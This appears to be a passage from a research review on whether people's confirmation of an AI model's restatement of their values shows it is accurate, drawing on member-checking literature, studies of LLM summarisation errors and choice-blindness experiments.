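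Journal reviewers often expect member checking. Susan Motulsky asked in the title of a 2021 article whether it is the "gold standard" of quality in qualitative research. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, guidance published in December 2025, lists the belief that it is the gold standard as one of ten misperceptions about such research. According to the guidance, participants often lack the preparation to judge findings that researchers have combined and stripped of context, and busy people don't have time to try. It recommends asking clarifying questions during the interview instead, when the person still has the context in mind. A model can easily do that, so this recommendation supports having a model check its interpretation during the conversation.

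### Why people don't say no

The anthropologist Sue Estroff raised an objection that applies fully to an AI model. She questioned whether participants really engage with a researcher's account of them or merely accept it. As Birt and colleagues report her argument, patients may defer to researchers as they accept a clinician's treatment decisions. If so, some of the agreement comes from the researcher's standing, and a respected researcher would get much of that agreement even for a bad summary.

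Disagreeing is even harder when the researcher is in the room. Birt and colleagues list this as an ethical problem with every face-to-face form of the check, and in a focus group a lone dissenter also has to contend with the rest of the group. A summary sent by post is easier to object to, but also easier to leave unanswered. Schafer and Phillippi (2025), in *Updating and Advancing Member-Checking Methods*, recommend video and other formats that people can respond to in their own time, which might bring in more replies without pressuring anyone.

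Researchers don't always want to hear objections. John Lane, who spent nine months studying an elementary school, admits he secretly hopes participants will decline his offer to read what he has written. His write-ups of individual interviews usually ran to more than 20 pages, and he didn't often hear back. Karmin Bourdo, the school's principal and later his co-author, was the only participant who asked for the full case study. She read it the same afternoon and wrote to him that evening suggesting they meet, but he took more than three months to reply.

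People don't always defer to the researcher. Rakowski and colleagues think the villagers felt able to disagree because of the pictures, the repeated visits and the Vietnamese research assistants who led the sessions. They also put men and women in separate groups, because older men and leaders tended to do most of the talking. Even so, participants who already knew the team spoke more freely than newcomers. Most of these measures work by lowering the interpreter's authority, and a developer could copy some of them, such as by having the model present its restatement as a rough draft. But the letter to the melanoma patients did this too, and few of them objected.

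### When the participant and the researcher disagree

Researchers have no agreed procedure for handling a participant's objection to an interpretation. The sociologist Howard Becker wrote in 1986 that he liked to let people see his accounts of them, but he did not think their displeasure was a reason to revise. Morse sees the lack of a procedure as a reason to avoid the check altogether, because a disagreement leaves the researcher in an "awkward position". That is a strange reason if the aim is to find mistakes, since a researcher who never asks will keep errors that participants might have caught.

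Lane and Bourdo propose a working rule that researchers revise an account when a change would make it more accurate and also strengthen the participant's trust, hold firm when the change would make it less accurate, and compromise when the change would help the relationship without harming accuracy. Their own case barely tested the rule. Over lunch, Bourdo pointed out minor factual mistakes and omissions and agreed that the findings were accurate overall, although it was hard for her to read that some of her teachers had found her intimidating. Her agreement is more convincing than most because people have an obvious motive to reject an unflattering account.

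The rule also assumes that the researcher can tell which version is more accurate, which is usually what the two of them disagree about. How to handle the disagreement depends on the kind of claim in dispute. A recording can settle whether the daughter said "Dad" or "family". Her word should normally prevail on what she meant by "couldn't live with". Neither her word nor the model's reading can settle whether she would really give up her job, so it makes sense to record both.

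Researchers and participants can also disagree because they have different views of knowledge. *Aligning Epistemology with Member Checks* describes a case in which this complicated the analysis. If one person expects a record of what happened and the other is offering an interpretation, they can argue for a long time without disagreeing about any fact. Participants may also have reservations without clearly rejecting an interpretation. Madill and Sullivan (2017) examined the difficult moments in three member-check conversations and found ambivalence as well as outright challenge. A system that accepts only "yes" or "no" can't record ambivalence, and it will count some ambivalent responses as "yes".

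Many defenders of member checking no longer justify it by its validity. Naidu and Prose (2018), in *Re-Envisioning Member Checking and Communicating Results as Accountability Practice in Qualitative Research*, point out that what researchers call data is, to participants, personal information about their lives, and they want researchers to return it as a matter of accountability. *Reconceptualizing the Member Check Interview* argues that researchers should not expect participants to stay the same, and that the check can aim at change as well as accuracy. Rakowski and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the practice, see its greatest value in dialogue and shared understanding, not in "confirming truth". These are good reasons for researchers to show participants what they have written, and would be good reasons for an assistant to show the daughter its notes. But member checking's defenders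 offer a company less support than it might expect for treating her yes as proof of accuracy.

### When a model writes the summary

Few researchers have returned a model's interpretation to participants and measured the result. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The researchers surveyed 1,800 American adults in July 2024. For about a third of them, a chatbot read each open-ended answer, assigned it to a category, such as a political issue or an occupation, and asked the person to confirm the category. Three human coders later categorised a sample of 100 answers to each question without asking the respondents.

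Averaged over five questions, respondents said yes to about 95% of the categories the chatbot proposed, while a majority of coders agreed with only about 75%. The gap was widest for people's preferred news source, at 93% against 61%. Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Some of it may instead arise because respondents knew what they had meant, while coders had only their words. That difference does not as easily explain why respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, when coders applied it to between 10% and 40% of answers. Respondents seem to have preferred a category that fit approximately to choosing none.

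The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, an old model, and a current model would propose fewer wrong categories. A larger share of confirmations would then be correct, but people would be no better at rejecting the wrong categories that remained.

In other recent studies, a researcher has mediated between the model and the participants. The sole analyst behind *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) had ChatGPT draft preliminary summaries of themes, checked the analysis against the transcripts, and presented preliminary findings to four of the five people interviewed. They confirmed some claims, qualified some and contradicted others, so participants can still object to a summary prepared with a model's help. Before publication, the analyst used Claude to compare every quotation with the transcripts and found several credited to the wrong participant. The participants may never have seen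 those quotations, but comparing the text with the transcripts is a much better way to catch such errors than discussing findings with participants.

Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, prepared reports for 12 American health centres on how they cared for people with diabetes. The models were good at sorting the material into themes, but their summaries were too general for the centres to act on. On remote appointments, for example, the model wrote that use varied with doctors' preferences and patients' access to technology. The researcher's version described who benefited, what got in the way and how one centre arranged the tests that patients must have in person. The researchers wrote the final reports themselves, so they didn't test whether the centres would have accepted the model's version, though the centres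 might well have, since it wasn't false.

In a study by Gheyi and colleagues, 66 participants each submitted ChatGPT's synthesis of their own interview. Participants could read the text first, but the researchers do not count submission as a member check. Their data support this decision, since one submission contained no interview content, only the assistant's generic offer to organise some. Whoever sent it almost certainly had not read it, but a system that treated submission as approval would have recorded that they were satisfied with it.

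### How the model's check differs

The model checks much sooner. The melanoma patients received their summary several months after the interview, when some had forgotten details and others had become more ill. The daughter reads hers within seconds and can still remember what she said, so she can judge well whether the restatement is faithful. But a delay also has advantages for accuracy. The daughter is still in the mood in which she spoke, and she probably won't mention now what she was too embarrassed to mention a minute ago. Hagens and colleagues gave people two weeks with their transcripts, and seven added statements they had not made in the interview.

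The model's restatement is also about the daughter alone. When a melanoma patient wrote "not in my case", the claim could still be true of people in general, but if the daughter says the same about "You put family above career", she rejects the whole claim. Her objection therefore counts for more than a participant's objection to a synthesis, and so does her agreement, if she has thought about it. But the restatement doesn't compare her with anyone else. The researchers who visited older people at home told them how they seemed to differ from other participants, whereas a person who hears only about herself may not notice that the description would fit almost anybody.

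A model can easily repeat the check. Birt and colleagues sent a single mailing, and they hold that after one reminder a researcher must accept that a person doesn't want to take part. A model can ask again next month, word the question differently, or ask the daughter to describe her priorities before it shows its own version. It can also hold up the conversation until she answers, which avoids non-responses like the 22 in Birt and colleagues' study. But some people who would otherwise not have replied will then say yes just to continue. If she approves the same sentence four times, the last three approvals add little, because she probably accepts it each time for the same reason.

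The largest difference is that the researchers had other evidence besides the participants' confirmation. In the melanoma study, Birt and colleagues reported that most patients agreed with them, but two researchers had also coded the interviews independently, a group of clinicians and psychologists had discussed the interpretation, and two people who had lived with melanoma had read some of the transcripts. Patients had also drawn their moles and marked events on a calendar. The researchers had laboratory measurements too, so they knew when a "small spot" had been at least five millimetres across. They chose not to correct the patient, because they wanted to know how the mole had seemed to that person.

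The daughter's yes is often the only evidence that the restatement is accurate. Usually no second analyst has read the conversation, and nobody has asked her sister. A developer could get some of the missing evidence by having a different model, or a person, write a restatement from the same three sentences without seeing the first. If the second restatement said that she was torn between her father and her job, it would conflict with the first, and that would be a reason to ask her again even though she had already said yes.

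## Whether the restatement is faithful to what the person said

A developer can test whether a restatement is faithful by comparing it with what the daughter said, without knowing anything else about her mind. She said, "I'd hate to give up my job, but I couldn't live with Dad being alone. My sister says I'm being dramatic. Money isn't the point." Researchers have run tests like this on summaries of meetings, medical consultations, broadcast interviews and political opinions. Few have run them on restatements of one person's values, so there is plenty of evidence on this premise, but most of it is indirect.

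### Kinds of error

A model can misreport the daughter in at least seven ways.

| Error | What the model might write | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "You'd be happy to leave your job." | She said she'd hate to |
| Unsupported addition | "You feel guilty about your father." | She didn't mention guilt |
| Omission | "You couldn't live with your father being alone," and nothing else | Her job, her sister and money are missing |
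| Changed strength | "You'd prefer your father to have company." | She said she "couldn't live with" the alternative |
| Lost condition | "You couldn't live with being away from your father." | She objected only to his being alone, and someone else could be with him |
| False ranking | "You put family above career." | She described a conflict and leaned one way, but didn't rank the two |
| Stereotype | "In your culture, children look after their parents." | The model inferred this from her surname |

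A contradiction is usually easy to spot. It is harder to notice when a restatement makes a value stronger or weaker than the person did, drops a condition, or ranks their values in a way they didn't, because it stays on the same subject and uses nearly the same words.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for summaries of dialogue. Its "changed meaning" category includes exaggeration and turning a question into a statement. Its "viewpoint distortion" category covers presenting a speaker's statement as fact. The daughter said that money isn't the point. If the model writes "Money plays no part in your decision", it presents her remark as a fact about her, but she may have made the remark because money was on her mind.

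They also count explanations the summariser made up, such as a note that someone asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) describes a similar fault in summaries of conversations where an assistant had made a mistake. Some summaries mentioned the mistake's emotional effect on the user, which nobody had brought up. A model that restates values is especially likely to add such things, because a value is often a person's reason for something and people leave many of their reasons unsaid.

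### Precision and recall

To measure these errors, researchers compare the two texts in both directions. They split the summary into single claims and look for each one in the transcript. Then they list the transcript's main points and look for each of those in the summary. This gives two figures:

precision = claims in the summary that the transcript supports ÷ all claims in the summary

recall = main points of the transcript that appear in the summary ÷ all main points of the transcript

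Suppose the model writes, "You'd hate to give up your job, you couldn't live with your father being alone, and you feel guilty." The transcript supports the first two of these three claims, so precision is 67%. If the daughter made four main points (her job, her father, her sister's opinion and money), the restatement includes only the first two, so recall is 50%.

If the model writes only "You couldn't live with your father being alone", precision rises to 1/1, or 100%, and recall falls to 1/4, or 25%. A model can raise its precision by leaving out whatever is doubtful or hard to put into words. Researchers who study summaries usually call precision "faithfulness" and recall "completeness", but a restatement needs both to be faithful to what the daughter said. A developer who reports only precision is therefore claiming too much.

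Both figures depend on human judgement. "You put family above career" has a precision of zero if the checker is strict and 100% if the checker accepts her leaning as support. People also disagree about what the main points are. In one large study, researchers judged whether disputed points were important enough to count, and their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the points concern her values, the daughter should have a say in which ones count, because an outsider might leave out her sister's remark even though it could be the part of the story that hurts most.

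Splitting a text into claims also loses the connections between them. Suppose the model writes, "You couldn't live with your father being alone, but you'd hate to give up your job. Your sister says you're being dramatic, and money isn't the point." This restatement would score 100% on both measures, even though it swaps the two halves of her first sentence around the "but", which makes her seem to be leaning towards her job.

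### What current models add and leave out

The study with the disputed points, *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), is also the largest recent test. It asked 28 models to summarise the same 1,800 conversations, with no other instruction. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafted the lists of main points, and the researchers ruled on those it later marked as doubtful. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then checked the 50,400 summaries. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest recall and precision overall.

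| Conversations summarised by GPT-5 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds | 81.7% | 96.4% |
| Broadcast interviews | 70.1% | 97.5% |
| Everyday chat | 81.8% | 93.1% |
| Medical consultations | 91.2% | 96.5% |

GPT-5 rarely added anything to the broadcast interviews but left out three in ten of the main points. A private interview about values may be easier, because the broadcasts averaged about six speakers and GPT-5 did much better on medical consultations, which had two. The daughter's message most resembles everyday chat, on which nearly all the models had their lowest precision. Zhou and colleagues think this is because such talk is informal and open-ended.

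Newer models leave out less of what the person said, but they are hardly less likely to add things the person didn't say. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a recall of 59.6% and a precision of 96.3%. GPT-5 improved recall by 22 points but barely improved precision. Reasoning at length before answering also improves recall but not precision. In Qwen3-235B, it raised recall from 59.8% to 68.9%, while precision fell from 95.3% to 93.9%. The more capable models released since the study probably have higher recall, but the study gives little reason to expect a similar gain in precision.

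Even with a precision of 96.4%, more than half of the summaries could contain a claim that the transcript doesn't support. The summaries in the study averaged about 22 claims. If each claim has a 96.4% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all 22 are supported is 0.964²², or about 45%. A restatement of one or two sentences has fewer claims to get wrong, but it also has to leave out more.

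Ramnath and colleagues had people do the checking, and the results look worse. Professional annotators checked 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, had written of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They found at least one invented or distorted claim in 70.3% of the summaries and an entire turn of the conversation missing from 29.7%. The annotators were strict, and a current model would probably do better.

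Most of the turns Llama skipped were in the middle of the conversation. This matters for interviews about values because people don't always begin with what they care about most. For example, some participants in Anthropic's large study talked about productivity before family.

GPT-5 also omits more than it invents or distorts when it works from documents. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared GPT-5's answers to questions about cancer research papers with experts' answers. In 75 answers, GPT-5 invented and distorted nothing but made 67 omissions.

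### From one remark to a general claim

A summary can also make a broader claim than its source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. It counted three kinds of change: from a claim about particular people to one about a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation. For example, "aspirin resulted in more blood clots among these patients" might become "aspirin is less effective".

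A restatement can change what the daughter said in all three ways. It can turn "I couldn't live with Dad being alone" into "You value family", present what she felt during a bad week as what she feels in general, and turn a description of her dilemma into "You should stay close to home."

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort. When the researchers asked only for a summary, 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries contained one, as did 65 of GPT-4o's, 46 of DeepSeek's, 41 of GPT-4.5's and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Experts who summarised medical articles for a journal did not broaden the conclusions significantly. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries.

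Peters and Chin-Yee treat Claude as an exception because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That may be too favourable to Claude 3.7, the newest version they tested. Its summaries contained 40 broad conclusions, only one fewer than those of GPT-4.5, which did differ significantly. The count was 19 for Claude 2 and 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used a different interface for the older version, so the trend isn't certain, but newer models from other companies also tended to generalise more. They suggest this is because companies train models on the ratings of people who prefer confident, widely applicable answers.

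These models date from March 2025 or earlier. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on interviews with 31 disabled students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant. Claude and a human researcher each gave short labels, called codes, to what the students said. One student worried that robots might have built-in "sexism, racism, and ableism", and Claude labelled this a concern about "bias and discrimination". Another, who has anxiety, found the robot's hand movements overwhelming, and Claude labelled them as overwhelming "for anxious users".

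Markelius and colleagues object that the first label drops the word that matters most in a study of disabled people, and that the second turns one person's experience into a claim about a group. The first objection is convincing, but the second is less so because the student said "for someone who has anxiety", which is already partly general. The researchers examined only six of the labels closely, and one person rated them, so the study shows that a recent model can make these errors but not how often it does.

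They also fault Claude for paraphrasing instead of interpreting. A student said that the robot's gestures were "quite lifelike" and "quite nice". The human labeled this "Body language", and Claude labeled it "Lifelike gestures positively noticed". Claude's label is better for telling the student what he or she said, because it keeps both the description and the approval, though a researcher building a theory may well want the human's. A developer who wants faithful restatements should be wary of copying the standards of qualitative analysis, because some of the abstraction that qualitative researchers value makes a restatement unfaithful.

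### Whose views go missing

When a model condenses many interviews, it tends to leave out the less common material. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) reports that a model sorted the material into fewer, larger themes than a human analyst did. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers found three themes that GPT-4o missed, and they tied people's emotions more precisely to circumstances such as the pandemic.

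*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how much is lost when AI models summarise political opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions each on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each participant whether most Americans would disagree with them. Eighteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised the opinions. The summaries represented those who said yes less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. When the researchers picked a "minority" at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002.

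The 0.08 gap is small, but it is larger than the 0.07 gap between the best and worst models on overall quality. The scores came from a small model that the researchers trained on people's ratings, and they correlated only moderately with those ratings (about 0.48).

Many people who thought they were in a minority held fairly ordinary views but expressed them with less confidence, using phrases like "I'm not sure". The researchers suggest that summaries are more likely to leave out hesitant statements. They base this on a few examples and didn't test it. If they are right, it matters a great deal for restating values, because people often hesitate when they talk about what is important to them. A summary of a single conversation may leave out a doubt the person mentions only once, just as a summary of many people's views may leave out an unusual opinion.

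Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) found in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* that the errors aren't random, so a researcher can't rely on averaging them out over enough people. They used 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and two versions of Llama 2 coded the same material with detailed instructions and worked examples.

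The models applied most codes far too often, and overused some more than others. Secular aspirations, such as wanting a child to live with dignity, appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in ChatGPT's. Anyone relying on ChatGPT would have concluded that these parents cared much less about religion, relative to other things, than they had said.

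For many codes, the models' errors also varied with the family's characteristics, such as whether the parent was a refugee and whether the child was a boy. ChatGPT's coding suggested that parents had low educational ambitions for sons more often than for daughters, but the sociologists' coding gave no evidence of this. Small models that the researchers trained on the sociologists' work showed such a bias in only one of 19 codes.

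GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are now very old models, and everyone's words had been machine-translated into English. Ashwin and colleagues' 2025 version lists Llama 3 among its keywords and reaches the same conclusion. Current models would surely make fewer errors, but those errors could still fall more heavily on some speakers. To find out, someone has to code a sample by hand and compare the errors across groups.

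The study shows that the models' errors had a pattern, but not that the models reasoned from a stereotype. Direct evidence of stereotyping is limited. Ramnath and colleagues looked for summaries that assumed something about a speaker's identity and found none, but the speakers in their conversations were called "Human" and "Assistant", which gave the model few clues about identity. They noticed such errors in other collections of dialogue and cite earlier research that found biases linked to age and to the nationality a name suggests. An assistant with a memory may know the daughter's name, age, job and home town, which would give it much more material for a stereotype than the models in these tests had.

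### Why values are harder to summarise than documents

A good summary of a scientific abstract reports its conclusion, but the daughter described a conflict without reaching one. A model that looks for her conclusion will have to make one up. The best summary of her message might be that she is torn, but that looks like a poor answer to a request to say what she values.

The transcript also has gaps that a paper usually doesn't. It doesn't show whether she left out her friends because they don't matter to her or because nobody asked. Yun and colleagues found that a model could wrongly treat silence on a subject as indifference to it.

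Values are also more abstract than most of what people say, so a model usually has to infer them. *Value Lens* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) tested a version of Llama 4 on identifying which of Schwartz's 19 values each of 7,600 short texts referred to. Only 25% of the values it identified were among the dataset's labels (precision), and it found 48% of the labelled values (recall). The best rival system's combined score for precision and recall was only slightly higher, so either the task is very hard or the labels are unreliable, and probably both.

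The system did best on concern for nature, which people tend to mention outright, with a combined score of 0.69 out of 1. It scored 0.10 on personal security, one of the values it was worst at finding. A woman who is frightened of being poor again would need the system to recognise that value.

Models were very precise when they summarised conversations, but ChatGPT's precision was very low when it labelled values in the Bangladeshi interviews. This is probably because a model writing a free summary can stick to what people said, so its main fault is leaving things out, whereas a model choosing from a list of values finds too many. A restatement such as "You put family above career" reads like a summary, but writing it is closer to labelling. GPT-5's 96.4% therefore probably overstates how precise a model would be when restating values.

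### Why the speaker is bad at spotting omissions

The daughter can check precision by reading each claim in the restatement and asking whether it is true of her. To check recall, she has to set the restatement aside, remember what she said, decide what was important, and then look for it in the restatement. The claims she has just read draw her attention to what the model kept.

If a restatement of a woman's long interview matched GPT-5's scores for broadcast interviews, about one in every 40 of its claims would be unsupported. She might reasonably conclude from reading it that the restatement was faithful. But three in ten of her main points would be missing, and her good impression of the rest would make her less likely to look for them.

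If the model left out her father, she would notice at once and say so. The omissions she misses will mostly be things she mentioned in passing, which aren't always minor. She wrote only four words about money, and they may be the most revealing in the message.

A fluent summary reads just as well with a point missing, so a reader's satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking the summary against the original. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that some researchers believe models have largely solved summarisation, partly because people tend to prefer the models' summaries to human ones. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know who had written which codes chose the model's over a human's 61% of the time. The researchers suggest that readability and polish may explain this, but the evaluators also praised the model's codes for analytical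 depth, so they may have been right.

### Quotations, lists of omissions and second models

Telling a model to be accurate can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. GPT-4o's count of broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80 out of 100, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24, so the instruction may help with some models. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to zero was more reliable. It cut the odds by about three-quarters compared with a common higher setting, but people using an ordinary chatbot usually can't change the temperature.

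A developer could instead print a quotation beside each claim, so that software can check whether the person said those words. *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sadki, 2026) describes a script that compares every quotation in a model-drafted report with the original text, character by character. It once stopped two reports because it couldn't match 17 quotations. Fourteen were exact, but formatting differences had prevented a match. The model had altered the other three by removing a stray space and smoothing a phrase. This is one organisation's account of its own system, but the check takes little computation and would work just as well on a chat.

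A genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim beside it. The model could print "I couldn't live with Dad being alone" next to "You put family above career", and the daughter might find the claim more convincing because her own words accompany it. Mougouei, Pham and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with explanations in *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts*. GPT-4 explained how pieces of phone software might violate users' values, and seven trained evaluators, who could question it and argue back, endorsed about 82% of its findings. The researchers then discovered that in some cases GPT-4 had persuaded the evaluators with long chains of reasoning that were hard to trace to the source, so further checks were needed.

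Quotations help most if the model has to quote the whole sentence. The daughter can at least see that she mentioned a downside if the model quotes "I'd hate to give up my job, but I couldn't live with Dad being alone." But quotations don't show what she said in the sentences that the model didn't use.

For those, the model could list what it left out: "You also mentioned your sister's opinion and said that money isn't the point. I haven't included either." The daughter could then check for omissions by reading the list, which is much easier than remembering what she said. Nobody appears to have tested whether people correct more omissions when they see such a list, but a model does seem able to write one. When Ramnath and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find turns missing from a summary, its balanced accuracy was 83%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 60%. Balanced accuracy averages a checker's success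 on faulty and sound cases, so guessing would score 50%. After a long conversation, the list would also have to be selective, so it could have omissions of its own.

A second model can also check the first one's claims, and such checkers have improved. Zhou and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 77% for GPT-4o and 87% for DeepSeek-V3.2 at judging whether a transcript supports a claim. But in Ramnath and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52% on "changed meaning", which includes exaggeration. Those scores are close to guessing. The researchers suspect that the models accept changes that strict human annotators don't. This may do little harm in most summaries, but a large part of restating values accurately is preserving differences in strength, such as that between "couldn't live with" and "would prefer not to". Newer models may be better at this, and a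 developer could test them on sentences with deliberately altered strength. It would also be sensible to use a checker from a different company, since models tend to favour their own output.

The easiest remedy may be a change of wording. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest making models report scientific results in the past tense, so that they don't present a finding about one group of patients as a general truth. The model could likewise tell the daughter, "You said you couldn't live with your father being alone." The past tense ties the claim to one occasion and leaves less room for exaggeration. But if she says yes, she confirms only that she said it, and the model would still have to ask whether it holds beyond this week.

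## Whether people notice and correct a wrong restatement

If a model misstates the daughter's values, she can correct it only if she notices the mistake and objects. She might not notice, because "You put family above career" is the sort of thing she could have said. Or she might notice, decide that it isn't worth arguing with a chatbot, and say yes. The system stores the same yes either way, but she needs help comparing the text with her own view in the first case and an easier way to object in the second.

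### Reversed moral opinions

Psychologists test whether people notice such errors by secretly changing what they have chosen or said and presenting the altered version as their own. A person who accepts the change shows *choice blindness*. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which people picked the more attractive of two women's faces and the researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. People missed 87% of these swaps when they happened.

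Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the same idea to moral opinions, which are more likely to be settled than opinions about a stranger's face. They gave 160 volunteers in a park a questionnaire on a clipboard. About half rated 12 general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can ever be permissible. The rest rated 12 issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of e-mail. Everyone answered on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree").

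Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and came off the page. Underneath were the same statements with their meaning reversed, so "ought to be forbidden" became "ought to be permitted". The person's mark was still beside them, so someone who had strongly agreed with one view now appeared to have strongly agreed with its opposite.

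The experimenter then asked each person to turn back, read three of the statements aloud and explain the ratings. Two of the three were reversed. After each reading, the experimenter summed up the person's position by asking "so you do agree that…?" or "so you don't agree that…?" People could easily correct the answer, since anyone can misread a form, and the researchers had told them there was no hurry and nobody would judge their opinions.

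The researchers counted 271 reversals, leaving out tricks that failed and neutral ratings, which a reversal doesn't change. People corrected 47.2% of them, including cases where someone said only afterwards, once the researchers had begun hinting at the trick, that something had felt wrong. Of the 160 people, 69% accepted at least one reversal. People were more likely to correct a reversal when they had a strong opinion on the issue, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals when they had given the most extreme rating, a 1 or a 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others.

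In their explanations, 53% of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original opinion. Three raters judged this unanimously from transcripts, without knowing the original answers.

The experimenter's question closely resembles the confirmation step. In both, a person says what she thinks, someone restates it in a sentence about her, and she accepts or rejects it. One of the principles had the same form as the model's sentence to the daughter. It ranked protecting citizens' personal integrity above promoting their welfare, and the reversed version put welfare first. People corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed views on issues in the news, so they were not noticeably better at correcting reversals of their general principles.

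Participants in the experiment were looking at what seemed to be their own answer in their own handwriting. The daughter knows that the model wrote the summary and that models make mistakes, so she should be readier to object. But models more often exaggerate, drop a condition or invent a ranking, and those errors should be harder to spot than a complete reversal like the one in the experiment.

### Other altered answers

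Later experiments altered people's answers to political questions, with mixed results. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered answers before a Swedish general election so that people appeared to belong to the opposing camp. People detected at most 22% of the changes.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used a tablet that moved some of the participants' answers across the midpoint of the scale. Each answer had a "change" button beside it, and the experimenter pointed this out to anyone who hesitated. Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment (140 people) and 50% in the second (232 people). Those who scored well on a short test of careful reasoning corrected more, but those who described themselves as politically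 involved did not.

The researchers asked for the same opinions again a week later. Where people had accepted an altered answer, their new answer was on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original one 41% of the time in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% for unaltered answers. This comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people tended to accept changes to opinions they held less confidently, and those may change anyway. Counting all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, is fairer because the tablet chose at random which to alter. Within minutes, these opinions had moved 12 or 13 points further towards the false position than the unaltered ones, on a 100-point scale. After a week, the difference was about 5 and 7 points in the two experiments. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*,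 Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found no such effect after a week when people chose between faces.

In Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tested 56 people face to face and several thousand online. The face-to-face group detected 40% of the changes made to their answers. The website showed each online participant four of their answers again, two of them altered, and asked whether they wanted to change each one. They asked to change 45% of the altered answers but also about 7% of the unaltered ones, so a few of the apparent detections were probably changes of mind or slips.

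The American experiments are the most relevant to exaggeration and understatement. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as experience and courage, shortly before the 2016 presidential election. The researchers then moved the most one-sided answers towards the middle, without reversing them. One man had placed his mark for experience 94% of the way towards Clinton. When the researchers showed him a mark at 59%, he explained that both candidates were experienced in their own fields. People corrected only 12% of the changes they discussed face to face, compared with 41% online.

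| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Share that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, moral opinions | Reversed the statement | 47% |
| Hall and colleagues, Swedish election | Moved answers to the opposing camp | At most 22% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, Swedish policies | Moved answers across the midpoint | 48% and 50% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, Argentine politics | Moved answers across the midpoint | 40% face to face, 45% online |
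| Strandberg and colleagues, Clinton and Trump | Moved answers towards the middle | 12% face to face, 41% online |

In each of these experiments, people let through about half of the changes or more. The exact rates depend too much on the experiments' designs to estimate how often users would correct a chatbot. The low American figure suggests that people are worse at catching a change in how strongly a view is stated than a change in which side it takes.

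### Annotators and models

People who help train AI models miss even more. Developers often train models on human choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people recruited online to do this work. Each read 20 pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one. After ten of the choices, a new page displayed an answer and asked for a justification. Six of these pages displayed the chosen answer, and four displayed the rejected one under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The participants didn't object to 91% of the 200 swaps.

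Their justifications suggest that some were hardly reading the page. In 34.5% of cases, the person described features of the answer they had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen. In 21%, they described the answer that had replaced it, and most of the rest wrote something too vague to match either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". So the 91% includes people who accepted the wrong choice as their own, people who were still thinking of the right one, and people who were not thinking much about either.

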